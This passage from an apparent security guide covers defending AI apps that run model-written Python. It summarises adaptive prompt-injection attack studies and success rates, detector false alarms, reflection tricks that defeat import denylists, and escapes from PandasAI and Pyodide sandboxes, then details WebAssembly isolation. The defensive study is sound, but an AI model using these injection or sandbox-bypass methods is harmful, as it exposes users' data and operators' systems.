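These attackers had advantages that real ones may lack. The researchers set no limit on computing power and gave the attacking model each classifier's confidence score, which a real service can hide. The high success rates are therefore good evidence that a determined attacker can get past these defences, but weaker evidence of how often a casual attacker would succeed. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller gap between static and adaptive attacks on one small model.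 Averaged across defences, the best static attack succeeded 21.7% of the time and the best adaptive attack 41.8%.

Nasr and colleagues also noted that in image recognition, training against a fixed set of attacks had failed, and only training against attacks invented during training had produced real robustness. OpenAI has since tried this on a large scale. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker earned a reward for each successful injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and completing their task. The researchers then used the attacker to help train GPT-5.6. In an exercise kept out of training, fewer than 4% of the attacker's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, even without any protection outside the model. But GPT-5.6 had learned from this same attacker, and one that attacks differently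 might succeed more often. The researchers call robustness "far from solved".

In November 2026, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested models, including Google's own, against a different attacker in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. In each of 100 scenarios, 16 agents worked together, sharing notes and a list of the best attempts so far. Each agent could query the target 20 times, for a total of 320 queries per scenario. The most robust target, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted in 66% of scenarios. Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three Chinese models with downloadable weights resisted in 1% each.

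The results depended heavily on the attacker's ability. Within 150 queries, Gemini 4 Argon resisted almost every attack when weaker Gemini models ran the attacking agents, but it resisted in 87% of scenarios when it attacked itself. A defence that looks sound today may therefore be weaker against a better attacking model.

Two features of the experiment probably raised the success rates. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they asked for harmless but irrelevant actions, such as logging someone's blood pressure during a tutoring booking, which the target could not block by detecting harm. In a smaller test with the outside defences on, a weaker model ran a version of the attack and succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, using at most 25 queries.

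### How small error rates add up

Suppose that a filter stops 99% of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops all of 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At 0.5%, 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of at least one success, and at 8.5% at least one success would be almost certain. The contestants could see the whole conversation they were attacking, so these rates are higher than an attacker without that view could expect.

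Treating attempts as independent is a simplification. Successes should become rarer as the easier scenarios run out, but attackers also learn from their failures. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly in line with attempts. Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that learning can outweigh the loss of easy scenarios. If every query had carried the same risk, a model that held out in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries would have held out in about 74% after 320, but Gemini 4 Argon held out in 66%.

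The second sum concerns false alarms. Suppose that an application screens a million documents, of which 100 are malicious, with a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. It raises

0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

false alarms. Even if the detector also catches all 100 malicious documents, about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. A person who spent one minute on each would need nearly 170 hours to find the real ones. The detector's accuracy is not to blame for most of this: attacks are so rare that a small error on everything else swamps them.

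Detectors often wrongly flag more than 1% of the text that agents actually read. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, replayed the correct tool calls for two sets of agent tasks and ran 15 detectors on the results, which were known to be harmless. The detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to over 90%. PIGuard classified the message "Password updated." as an attack with full confidence. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30% of the results in AgentDojo, which would have blocked 69% of the tasks because most tasks need several results.

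Liu then set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, and measured how many attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, an older benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo. Its training data included more than a thousand inputs from BIPIA. The best detector for agents, from Horizon-Labs, was trained on text that looks like tool results. It caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and every attack on the other set of agent tasks, with almost no false alarms at its normal setting, but it caught only 37.7% on BIPIA. A developer should therefore test a detector on the application's own data before trusting a published score. All of Liu's attacks were static, so an attacker who adapted to the detector would lower these detection rates.

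Retraining a detector on new attacks can make it miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), a study of hostile pop-ups on web pages, retraining cut the share of successful attacks on one agent from 91.5% to zero but raised the detector's false alarm rate on legitimate pop-ups from 1.1% to 38.9%. On a second agent, the false alarm rate rose to 76.7%.

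### Inspecting generated code

Python has a strict grammar, which might make code seem easier to check than prose. Python programs use `import` to load modules, which are collections of ready-made functions. The simplest check is an import denylist, which refuses any program that imports a dangerous module, such as the one that runs operating-system commands.

This fails in Python because the language supports reflection, which lets a running program inspect and use its own parts. A program can assemble a function's name as text while it runs, then use that text to look up the function, so a checker that searches the source for the forbidden name will not find it. A program can also often go from an object to the module that defined it, and from there to other modules which that module imported. The chart assistant needs pandas, the standard Python library for tables, and loading pandas brings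 many other modules into memory, where they remain even if `import` is blocked.

An allowlist over the syntax tree is stricter than a denylist. A parser converts the program into a tree of operations, so that `sales / population` becomes a division with two names beneath it. The checker accepts only the operations and functions on its list, so by default it rejects unfamiliar tricks that a denylist would permit.

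A list of permitted functions long enough for real data analysis contains powerful ones. The usual pandas function for loading a table accepts a web address as well as a file name, so a checker that permits it without examining its arguments also permits network access. Someone has to review every listed function for risky capabilities like this one, and repeat the review when the library changes.

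A second model can also review the code and detect, for example, that a program meant to draw a chart is reading a password file, which no list of permitted operations would reveal. However, prompt injection can affect this model too, because an attacker may have influenced the text it reviews, including the program's comments. Liu's study of text gives some idea of the accuracy. Two small general-purpose models, given the user's request, detected between 54% and 78% of the attacks in the agent tasks at a 1% false-alarm rate. Larger models may do better.

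### What Rice's theorem rules out

No checker can avoid all these errors. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, any non-trivial property of what the program computes, meaning one that some programs have and others do not.

The same reasoning covers actions such as using the network. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever send data. Take any program that does not use the network, and add a line at the end that sends one byte. The new program sends data exactly when the original finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

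The theorem applies only to what programs do, so a checker can still decide perfectly whether the source contains the word `import`. A checker can also avoid approving any harmful program, provided that it rejects some harmless ones too. An allowlist tries to make that trade. The theorem also applies only to languages that can express any computation, so a designer can escape it by choosing a more limited language. Strictly speaking, it does not apply to real computers, because their memory is finite, but a checker could not examine all their possible states in a reasonable time.

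The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from running a program for ten seconds and stopping it if it tries to open a connection. A sandbox does roughly this. It only has to check each action as the program attempts it, which is far easier than predicting every action in advance.

### PandasAI, from disclosure to fix

PandasAI is an open-source library that, much like the chart assistant, answers questions about tables by having a model write Python. An outside researcher publicly reported a problem with it in April 2023. Its makers later tried to restrict what the generated code could do, but OSV's *Code execution in pandasai* (2026) records another flaw after that attempt. An attacker could put an English description of a program into a table, and PandasAI would generate the program and run it.

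NVIDIA's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, came across the library while reviewing an internal analytics tool. NVIDIA reported further problems to the makers on 27 June 2024. On 16 July the makers released changes that dealt with NVIDIA's demonstration. In October NVIDIA brought in the CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers disclose flaws. On 20 November the makers confirmed that they had dealt with the original demonstration, and five days later NVIDIA sent them a new demonstration that bypassed the changes.

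The flaw received its public number, CVE-2024-12366, on 11 February 2025, more than seven months after NVIDIA's first report. According to CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), NVIDIA had bypassed the library's import restrictions, jailbreak protection and allowlists. One route was the kind described above, through modules that a trusted library had imported. PandasAI versions up to 2.4.3 had the flaw.

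The makers responded with a choice of security settings, a model that reviews the code, and an optional sandbox based on Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past the reviewing model and regards the sandbox as the real remedy.

The sandbox remained optional. In *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor*, a researcher using the name YLChen-007 reported that version 3 had removed the syntax-tree checks as part of the move to sandboxing but ran code without a sandbox unless the developer supplied one, so applications with the default settings had neither protection. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published *CVE-2026-4998* on 28 March 2026. The record covers versions up to 3.0.0 and notes that the makers did not respond to the report. PandasAI's *Privacy & Security* documentation strongly recommends the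 sandbox for public-facing applications and untrusted input, but developers must install it and pass it in themselves.

### Reducing what a program can express

A developer can give the model a smaller language instead of checking full Python. The smallest is a fixed set of functions with typed parameters, each of which accepts only a declared kind of value. The chart assistant could offer one function that divides one column by another and one that draws a bar chart. The model would choose a function and fill in column names from a list, so there would be no model-written code to inspect.

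*Econstellar* (Bhandari, 2026) describes a public research service built this way. Anyone can call it, directly or through a model, but a request may contain only the name of one of 17 statistical methods and its parameters. The service rejects anything else before it starts a process. The main remaining danger is that someone overloads the service or runs up its bill, so it limits how many requests each address can make. It also runs each analysis without network access and with a time limit, in case one of the methods has a flaw.

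A menu of functions limits what code can run only if the functions' parameters are limited too. If one function accepts a formula as free text and passes it to Python, harmful code can run again. Users also cannot ask for anything the developer did not foresee, so a customer who wants sales per head adjusted for inflation has to wait for a new function.

Monty, from the software company Pydantic, is a compromise. It is an interpreter, written in the programming language Rust, that runs a subset of Python. According to Pydantic's *monty 0.0.21*, Monty does not contain the standard Python interpreter or any components written in C. A Monty program starts with no access to files, passwords or the network, and reaches them only through functions that the developer provides. Reflection is much less useful to an attacker in Monty because the dangerous modules are not in memory.

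In February 2026, Monty's Python subset did not yet support classes, a basic way of organising code. Willison (2026), in *Running Pydantic's Monty Rust sandboxed Python subset in WebAssembly*, argues that this matters little when a model writes the code, because the model can read the error message and try another approach. Monty also cannot load pandas, which relies on compiled C code. A model could still calculate sales per head with a simple loop and pass the result to a charting function that the developer provides.

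| | Fixed menu | Monty | Full Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| What hostile code can do | Nothing, since the model supplies only choices and values | Call the functions provided, unless it finds a flaw in the interpreter | Anything the application can do, or anything the sandbox permits if there is one |
| What users can ask for | Only what the developer foresaw | Most calculations, but not with compiled libraries | Almost any analysis |
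| Start-up time | No interpreter needed for generated code | Microseconds inside the application | Hundreds of milliseconds in a container |

The times in the last two columns are Pydantic's own figures. According to its product page, a complete new session takes milliseconds, not microseconds. Either is short enough to give every request a fresh interpreter, so one customer's program leaves nothing behind for the next.

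Pydantic has tested Monty's safety by paying people to break it. The first contest, in April 2026, offered $5,000 for reading a secret from the machine that ran the interpreter. It drew about 1.5 million requests, and Pydantic reports that someone escaped the interpreter and took the secret in less than 48 hours. A second researcher found a lesser weakness in the simulated file system. Rust normally prevents the memory errors behind many escapes, but Monty has a few sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can suspend Rust's checks. Pydantic fixed the flaw and reviewed the unsafe code around it.

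Pydantic's *Hack Monty Round 3 & Round 2 results* reports that nobody escaped in the second round, and the company offered up to $20,000 in a third round in August. This is encouraging, although a contest reveals only the flaws that entrants find and report. Version 0.0.21 still carried a warning that Monty was experimental and "not ready for prime time". A small language reduces the code that has to be correct, but a mistake in that code can still give an attacker control of the whole machine, so it makes sense to run Monty inside another sandbox.

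### Why keep an imperfect filter?

Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors a "useful—but limited" part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Many attackers will not spend hundreds of queries on one target. They may also find it hard to practise elsewhere first, since attacks developed on small open models did not work on frontier models such as GPT-5 in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). An attacker who has to practise on the real service leaves a record of failed attempts, and the operator can respond by slowing down or closing the account.

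Filters are also more reliable when their task is narrower. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine defences meant to keep secrets out of a model's replies. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary application code that checked each reply before sending it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. When developers know what must not leave the system, their code can search for it directly, without judging whether untrusted text is an instruction.

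The system can respond to an alarm without blocking the task. If the detector flags the population page, the chart assistant can extract the numbers and keep the prose out of the prompt, as it should probably do anyway. A false alarm then barely affects the user, so the developer can set a more sensitive threshold.

For code, even a denylist can catch some of the model's own mistakes. If a model misinterprets a request and tries to delete a folder, it will usually use the most obvious command, which a simple check will catch. An attacker will avoid such obvious commands, so the developer still needs a sandbox to contain whatever the check misses.

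## How does WebAssembly confine a program?

The chart assistant needs a sandbox that runs whatever Python the model writes but keeps it away from the server's files, passwords and network. WebAssembly (Wasm) suits this job because it has no instruction for opening a file or contacting another machine. A Wasm program can only calculate, use its own memory and call functions that the host has given it.

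Wasm is like machine code for a processor that doesn't physically exist. A runtime translates it into instructions for the real processor. Every major browser has included a runtime since 2017, and servers can use a standalone one such as Wasmtime, maintained by the non-profit Bytecode Alliance. W3C's *WebAssembly Specification* defines version 1.0 of the format. The current version is much larger, as *Wasm 3.0* (Rossberg, 2025) explains, but it confines programs in the same way.

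Developers can compile languages such as C or Rust directly to Wasm. Python programs can create new code while they run, so they need a full interpreter, and developers compile that interpreter instead. Willison (2026), in *Running Python code in a sandbox with MicroPython and WASM*, describes compiling MicroPython, a compact version of Python, into a 362 KB file that runs inside Wasmtime. The interpreter reads the model's program as data and executes it inside the sandbox.

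This makes reflection much less dangerous. A program inside Wasm might still reach the module that runs operating-system commands, as in PandasAI, but the module could not run a command unless the host had supplied a function for it.

### Checks before the program runs

A Wasm file, or module, lists its functions, its memory and everything it needs from outside. The runtime decodes and validates the file, and does not run it if any function breaks the rules.

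Many of the rules concern types. Version 1.0 has four value types: integers and floating-point numbers, each in 32 and 64 bits. Instructions take their inputs from a stack of values and put their results back on it. The validator goes through each function in order, tracking the type of every value on the stack. If an instruction that adds two 32-bit integers would receive a floating-point number as input, the validator rejects the module.

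Ordinary machine code can jump to almost any address, including the middle of a function. Wasm arranges each function in nested blocks, and a branch can only target a block that encloses it. Wasm code is also stored outside the memory that the program can write to, so an attacker cannot write new instructions and jump to them.

A direct call identifies a function by its number, which the validator can check in advance. In other calls, the choice of function depends on data, such as when the interpreter looks up the function for a Python operation. For these, the program supplies a position in a table of functions. As the program runs, the runtime checks that the position holds a function with the expected parameter and result types. If it doesn't, the program traps, meaning it stops at once and the host receives an error. Wasm 3.0 adds references that carry a function's exact type, so the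 validator can check the type in advance.

When a function finishes, the processor continues from a stored return address. C programs normally keep this address in the same memory as their data, and a classic attack overflows an array to overwrite it. A Wasm runtime keeps return addresses on a separate stack that Wasm instructions cannot access, as WebAssembly's *Security* explains.

A malicious program can pass every one of these checks, but it still has no instruction that reaches outside the sandbox.

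### Linear memory

Most of a program's data is in its linear memory, a single row of bytes numbered from zero. When the program uses address 16, it gets byte 16 of this row, and the runtime works out where that byte is in the real machine. The memory grows in pages of 64 KiB, or 65,536 bytes. The WebAssembly specification limits a memory with 32-bit addresses to 65,536 pages, or 4 GiB.

Each instruction that reads or writes memory combines an index i, which the program calculates as it runs, with an offset o, which is fixed in the code. If the instruction accesses n bytes and the memory has p pages, the access is valid only when

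i + o + n ≤ 65,536 × p

A two-page memory has 131,072 bytes, numbered 0 to 131,071. A 4-byte load at address 131,070 needs bytes 131,070 to 131,073. The last two do not exist, so the program traps. The last address at which a 4-byte load works is 131,068.

The index and the offset can each be as large as 2³² − 1, so their sum may not fit in 32 bits. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding an offset of 2 to the largest index would wrap round to 1, which is a valid address. The specification prevents this by requiring a 33-bit result.

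### Guard pages

A runtime can enforce the rule by adding a comparison before every load and store, but Wasmtime's tuning guide reports that programs then take 1.2 to 1.8 times as long. Runtimes usually avoid most of these comparisons by using the processor's memory protection.

A 64-bit machine has far more addresses than memory. A runtime can reserve a range of addresses without using any physical memory, and the processor raises a fault if a program touches the unused part. The highest address at which a 32-bit load can start is

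(2³² − 1) + (2³² − 1) = 2³³ − 2

which is just under 8 GiB. Suppose that the runtime reserves 8 GiB for each guest, plus a little more because a load can extend a few bytes past its starting address. It makes only the guest's own pages accessible. Every load the guest can express then falls either in its own memory or on an inaccessible guard page. The runtime catches the processor's fault and turns it into a trap. In the two-page example, the inaccessible part begins exactly at byte 131,072, because Wasm's 64 KiB page is a whole number of the processor's pages.

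On 64-bit machines, Wasmtime reserves less than 8 GiB by default. Its API documentation lists 4 GiB for the memory and 32 MiB for the guard region after it. The 4 GiB covers every possible index, and the guard region covers offsets up to 32 MiB. Larger offsets are rare, and the compiler adds an explicit check for them. Firefox's engine uses almost the same layout, according to SpiderMonkey's *Is Memory64 actually worth using?* (2025).

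Wasmtime also places a guard region before the memory. Correctly compiled code never touches it, but it would catch the error if a compiler bug made the code treat a large index as a negative number. The API documentation gives this region the same default size of 32 MiB, although Wasmtime's *Security* still gives 2 GB.

Wasm 3.0 allows 64-bit memories for programs that need more than 4 GiB. A 64-bit index can express every address in the machine, so a runtime cannot reserve enough address space to catch every bad access and has to add explicit checks. The SpiderMonkey team reports that this slows programs by between 10% and more than 100%. The chart assistant should therefore use a 32-bit memory unless its customers upload spreadsheets too large to process in 4 GiB.

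### Imports

A module can affect things outside itself only through its imports, which are the functions and other items that the host supplies when it starts the module. A module with no imports can calculate a result and return it, but cannot read a file or check the time.

The module must list its imports, so the host can inspect them before running any code. *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors* (McCann, 2026) applies this to an AI workflow system whose steps may propose actions but not perform them. An earlier version ran on the Erlang language's virtual machine and searched the code for forbidden modules, but programs could evade the search, much as they can in Python. The new version compiles each step to Wasm, compares its imports with an allowlist and signs the result. The system refuses to load a step without a valid signature, and verification took about 40 microseconds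 in tests. McCann's pen-and-paper proofs assume that five parts of the runtime system work correctly.

An import list shows which functions a program can call, but not always what those functions will let it do. For example, a program that imports a function for opening files might be able to open one file or all of them.

### WASI

A Python interpreter needs files, a clock and a source of random numbers. WASI is the standard set of interfaces through which a host can provide them. It is based on capabilities, each of which explicitly grants access to one resource. A program cannot reach a resource without a capability for it. On Linux or Windows, by contrast, a program normally inherits all the permissions of the user who started it, which security engineers call ambient authority.

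The host grants access to files by opening a directory in advance and giving the guest a handle, a number that stands for that directory. When the guest wants to open `sales.csv`, it passes the handle and the file's path to the runtime, which looks for the file inside the directory and refuses any path that leads out of it. A guest without a directory handle cannot open any files, because WASI has no function that opens a file by path alone.

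Versions of WASI differ in how much a program's file shows about these grants. WASI's *Security* explains that a version 0.1 module imports general functions and receives its handles only when it starts, so its file does not show which directories it can use. In version 0.2, network access, files, clocks and random numbers are separate imports, so a reviewer who finds no network import in the file knows that the program cannot open a network connection.

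The developers of WASI released version 0.3.0 on 11 June 2026. Its main change is to how programs wait for slow operations. In version 0.2, each component managed its own waiting, so components that used streams did not work well together. Bytecode Alliance's *WASI 0.3* explains that the host now manages waiting for all components. The new version also drops the requirement to pass a network handle with every connection, but the host still decides whether the guest gets network access.

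WASI's security page describes this sandboxing as stronger than typical operating-system process isolation. That is fair for default permissions, since a WASI program starts with none. But an operating system uses the processor to give each process separate memory. A Wasm guest, however, often shares a process with its host, so a mistake in the runtime can expose everything in that process.

Some runtimes offer WASI but do not treat it as a security boundary. Node.js, which is widely used to run JavaScript on servers, supports WASI's capability features, but according to its documentation they do not provide secure sandboxing. A developer therefore has to check the runtime's security policy as well as the interface.

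### The component model

Functions in version 1.0 of Wasm can exchange only numbers. To pass text, a program writes it into linear memory and sends its position, so the receiver needs access to that memory. The component model, a layer on top of core Wasm, lets programs exchange text, lists and other structured values without sharing memory. Developers describe each function in an interface language, and the runtime copies values between components according to that description.

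The chart assistant could use one component to parse spreadsheets and another to run the Python interpreter. If a malformed spreadsheet corrupted the parser's memory, the interpreter's memory would be unaffected. The interpreter also wouldn't need access to the original file.

Bytecode Alliance's *The Road to Component Model 1.0* (2026) reports roughly 3.5 times overhead on simple calls between components, which the developers plan to reduce. This probably would not matter for an application that passes one table to the interpreter and receives one chart.

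The component model is already in production use, but version 1.0 still depends on several improvements and on native support in at least two browser engines. One planned addition would let a component mark an import as optional. Without this, a language's standard library can make every program import files and network sockets, even if the program uses neither. The host can supply functions that refuse every request, but the import list still overstates the access the program needs.

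### Limits on time and memory

A confined program can still run forever, so the host needs a way to stop it. In Wasmtime, the host can set a limit on the guest's work, measured in units of fuel. The compiler adds code that counts the fuel used, and the guest traps when it reaches the limit. A program with the same starting state stops at the same point each time, which makes failures easy to reproduce. However, fuel is hard to translate into seconds. Willison gave his MicroPython sandbox a default of 20 million units and is not confident that this is the right amount.

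Epochs limit running time more directly. The host advances a shared counter at regular intervals, and the guest's compiled code compares the counter with a deadline each time it enters a function or repeats a loop. The guest cannot skip these checks. Programs run two to three times faster with epochs than with fuel in some measurements, but epochs stop a program at a less predictable point. Wasmtime's developers are working on a method with lower overhead, in which the guest repeatedly reads from a page of memory that the host makes inaccessible when time runs out. On one benchmark, this added 2.8% to the running time, compared with 14.4% for epochs.

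Neither fuel nor epochs can interrupt a guest that is waiting for the host. If the guest asks to sleep for an hour, none of its code runs during that time, so no check happens. The host needs its own time limit for such calls. Epochs also can't interrupt an instruction while it copies a large block of memory, because the check happens only before the copying begins. A memory limit keeps this delay short.

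The host needs to limit memory because a 32-bit guest can otherwise grow to 4 GiB. A hundred simultaneous requests, each with its own guest, could then use 400 GiB. Wasmtime lets the host refuse any growth beyond a chosen size. When it does, the interpreter usually reports that it is out of memory.

### Grants for the chart assistant

Before the model's program runs, the application fetches the population page and writes the checked figures to simple files. The program needs to read those files and save a chart. The time and memory limits below are examples, and a developer would set the real ones by measuring ordinary requests.

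| Resource | What the host grants | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and population data | One read-only directory for this request | Other customers' files stay out of reach |
| Python's library files | One read-only directory | The interpreter loads its modules from here |
| Finished chart | One empty, writable directory with a size limit | The application collects the image and deletes the directory |
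| Printed output | A limited amount, which the application captures | Unlimited output could fill the server's disk |
| Random numbers | Yes | Python uses them when it starts |
| Clock | Low precision | A precise clock helps with timing attacks |
| Environment variables | None | They often contain passwords and keys |
| Network | None | The application has already fetched the page |
| Running time | 10 seconds | Stops endless loops |
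| Memory | 1 GiB | Stops one request from exhausting the server |

Printed output can also contain control codes that make some terminals write files or run commands. Wasmtime neutralises these codes when it prints directly to a terminal, but an application that captures the output has to neutralise them itself before a developer views the output.

As with Monty, each request should get a fresh interpreter. Even with these limits, a hostile program can still draw a false chart, because that requires the same access as drawing an accurate one.

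### Memory errors inside the guest

The runtime checks that each access falls within linear memory, but not that it falls within the right object. If a C program writes 50 bytes into a 40-byte array, the extra 10 bytes overwrite whatever follows the array in memory.

Lehmann, Kinder and Pradel found in *Everything Old is New Again* (2020) that some of these errors were easier to exploit in Wasm than in ordinary programs. An ordinary program can mark constants as read-only, put inaccessible pages between areas of its memory, and randomise where those areas are. Linear memory had none of these protections, so an attacker could overwrite text that the programmer believed to be constant. If the program then passed that text to a powerful host function, such as one that runs commands, the damage could spread beyond the guest.

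The researchers built complete attacks on example programs for browsers, Node.js and standalone runtimes. They also examined compiled programs, including some from real websites, to see how common the conditions for such attacks were. A third of all functions in these programs kept data on an unprotected stack in linear memory, and about half could be reached by calls that take their target from linear memory. The type check on these calls limits which functions an attacker can choose, but a wrong function will still pass if its types match.

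Release 3.0 of the WebAssembly specification (WebAssembly, 2026) still warns that a program in an unsafe language can corrupt its own memory. It now lets one module use several separate memories, so a developer could keep private data away from the rest, but existing programs do not get this protection automatically.

Corruption inside the guest matters less for the chart assistant because an attacker who controls the model's program can already run any Python there. But if the developer relies on the interpreter to enforce a rule, such as a ban on calling a certain host function, an attacker who corrupts the interpreter can bypass it. The host should enforce such rules.

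Willison's sandbox includes 78 lines of C that an AI coding agent wrote to connect Python to host functions. He reasons that a flaw in this code would, at worst, make a run fail. This is slightly too optimistic, because a flaw might also let a program call any of the supplied host functions with arguments that the C code would normally block.

### Speculative execution

Modern processors often predict the result of a comparison and continue working before the comparison finishes. If the prediction was wrong, they discard the results, but the discarded work can leave traces in the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. In a Spectre attack, the attacker measures how long later operations take and may be able to work out secret data from those timings.

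A bounds check is one of these comparisons, so the processor might wrongly predict that an access is valid and briefly read data beyond the guest's memory, even though the program would later trap. W3C's specification leaves protection against such leaks to the host.

Wasmtime's compiler protects table lookups, branches with many possible targets and explicit memory checks against some forms of Spectre. With the default guard pages, most memory accesses have no explicit check, so the processor has no comparison to mispredict, but the compiler also adds no Spectre protection to these accesses. Wasmtime's security page describes the existing measures as basic, with more expected. Keeping the application's secret keys in a separate process from the guest is therefore safer.

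### The risk in host functions

Each function the host supplies gives the guest some of the host's power. The guest can call these functions at any time, in any order and with any arguments of the right type.

Suppose the developer lets the program fetch exchange rates through a function that accepts any web address. A hostile program can then use the function to send the sales figures to a stranger, even though the Wasm sandbox works as designed. A safer function would accept only a three-letter currency code and build the address itself, like the safer design for TicketOracle.

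Host functions also have to treat their arguments as untrusted input. When a guest passes text by giving its position and length in linear memory, the host must check that the whole range lies inside that memory. A host function that skips this check could let the guest read or overwrite the host's own data, which Wasm otherwise prevents.

### What the formal proofs cover

Researchers have proved several parts of this system correct, including Wasm's type system. *A Program Logic for First-Order Encapsulated WebAssembly* (2018) notes an existing machine-checked proof that the type system is sound, meaning that a valid program cannot break the type rules when it runs exactly as the specification describes. The proof does not cover the runtimes people use, which may contain mistakes.

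Some interpreters have also been proven to follow the specification. Developers use one of these, WasmRef-Isabelle, as a reference when they test faster runtimes with random programs. Most production runtimes compile Wasm to machine code, which is harder to verify. *Extending Lifetime of Embedded Systems by WebAssembly-based Functional Extensions Including Drivers* (2025) describes verifying such compilers as an open question.

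Researchers have formally verified part of Cranelift, Wasmtime's main compiler. Cranelift uses rules to replace each operation in its internal version of a program with machine instructions, and the researchers checked that these instructions compute the same result as the operation. This does not prove that the rest of the compiler or the runtime is correct.

The formal model behind the proof also has to be updated when the code changes. Wasmtime 32.0.0 introduced a rule that let a guest escape the sandbox on ARM processors, but nobody had added the rule to the model. The developers found the mistake in spring 2026 with the help of language models. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that verification flagged the same mistake once the formal model was up to date. The developers now plan to run the verification automatically on every change to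 the rules.

In 2022, Jay Bosamiya, Wen Shih Lim and Bryan Parno presented two compilers for provably safe sandboxing. The first, vWasm, has a machine-checked proof that the code it produces stays within its own memory. The proof does not show that the compiled program computes the right answer, but confinement does not require that. The second, rWasm, translates Wasm into the safe part of Rust and relies on the Rust compiler to prevent memory errors. Programs compiled with rWasm run faster than those compiled with vWasm, but their safety depends on the Rust compiler, which is much larger.

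A cautious runtime saves and clears the processor's registers whenever control passes between guest and host, which takes time. *Isolation Without Taxation* (Kolosick, Narayan and colleagues, 2021) shows that an ordinary function call is just as secure if the compiled code meets certain formal conditions. Using such calls made image rendering in Firefox up to 29.7% faster.

WaVe, a runtime from 2023, has a proof that its handling of the guest's WASI calls preserves memory isolation and enforces the limits on the guest's access to files and the network. The proof assumes that the operating system works correctly and that the guest's compiled code stays within its memory. Justifying the second assumption requires something like vWasm. The proofs for vWasm and WaVe don't cover speculative execution, and Wasmtime uses neither system.

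## How well has the WebAssembly boundary held in practice?

A WebAssembly sandbox can fail because the product around it gives guest code too much access, or because a bug in the runtime lets it escape. Researchers found serious cases of both in 2025 and 2026.

### Pyodide's bridge to its host

Developers who want full Python and its data libraries inside Wasm often choose Pyodide. Its makers compile the standard Python interpreter with Emscripten, which turns C programs into Wasm. C programs rely on an operating system, so Emscripten also generates JavaScript to take the place of one. When a Python program opens a file in `/tmp`, for example, this JavaScript normally looks for it among JavaScript objects in memory, not on the real disk.

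The generated JavaScript connects the guest to the host. Some of its functions copy data into and out of linear memory. Others run text from the guest as JavaScript in the host. *Sandcastles, Not Sandboxes* (Tokarev and Pearl, 2026) explains that Emscripten includes these functions by default. A guest that can call them gets the same access as the host's own JavaScript, even though it still cannot read bytes outside its linear memory.

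The amount of access depends on where Pyodide runs. In a browser, JavaScript can change the web page but cannot open the user's files without permission. In Node.js, it can normally read files, start other programs and use the network with all the rights of the server process. Deno, another JavaScript runtime for servers, blocks each of these unless the developer allows it.

### Cyera's study of seven products

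Tokarev and Pearl, of the security company Cyera, tested seven products that run Python in Pyodide and got past the restrictions in all of them. Each product tried to control programs from inside Python, mainly with a denylist of modules. But Python's standard `ctypes` module can call compiled functions directly, and some of the functions compiled into Pyodide lead to the host. The products had blocked the Python version of an action but left the lower-level function behind it accessible. Reflection could also recover some of the blocked modules, as it can in ordinary Python.

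| Product | What it runs in Pyodide | Host | CVE and score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n8n | Python steps in automated workflows | Node.js | CVE-2025-68668, 9.9 | Moved Python to a separate process |
| Grist | Spreadsheet formulas | Node.js | CVE-2026-24002, 9.1 | Moved Pyodide to Deno with restricted permissions |
| Terrarium | Code from users or models | Node.js | CVE-2026-61522, 9.3 | Archived the project without fixing the flaw |
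| smolagents | Code from models | Deno | CVE-2026-10613, 8.3 | Removed the feature |
| langchain-sandbox | Code from users or models | Deno | None | Archived the project |
| stlite | Data dashboards, including desktop versions | A browser environment, or Node.js if the developer chooses it | None | Left isolation to deployers |
| cibuildwheel | Tests of Python packages before release | Node.js | None | Left isolation to deployers |

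The damage from an escape depends on what the host process holds. OSV's *CVE-2025-68668* (2025) notes that an attacker needs an n8n account with permission to create or change workflows. n8n connects a company's services to each other, so an employee trusted with one workflow could have obtained the database passwords and access keys for many others.

Terrarium, from the AI company Cohere, accepted code without a login in the configuration that Tokarev and Pearl tested. Cohere fixed a separate sandbox escape in the last version before archiving the project, so users may think that version is safe.

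With cibuildwheel, a compromised dependency could introduce a hostile test. Maintainers often run tests in the same automated job that publishes the package. A hostile test that escaped the sandbox could steal the publishing credentials or alter the package, and so reach everyone who installs it. This risk applies only to maintainers who use cibuildwheel's experimental Pyodide option.

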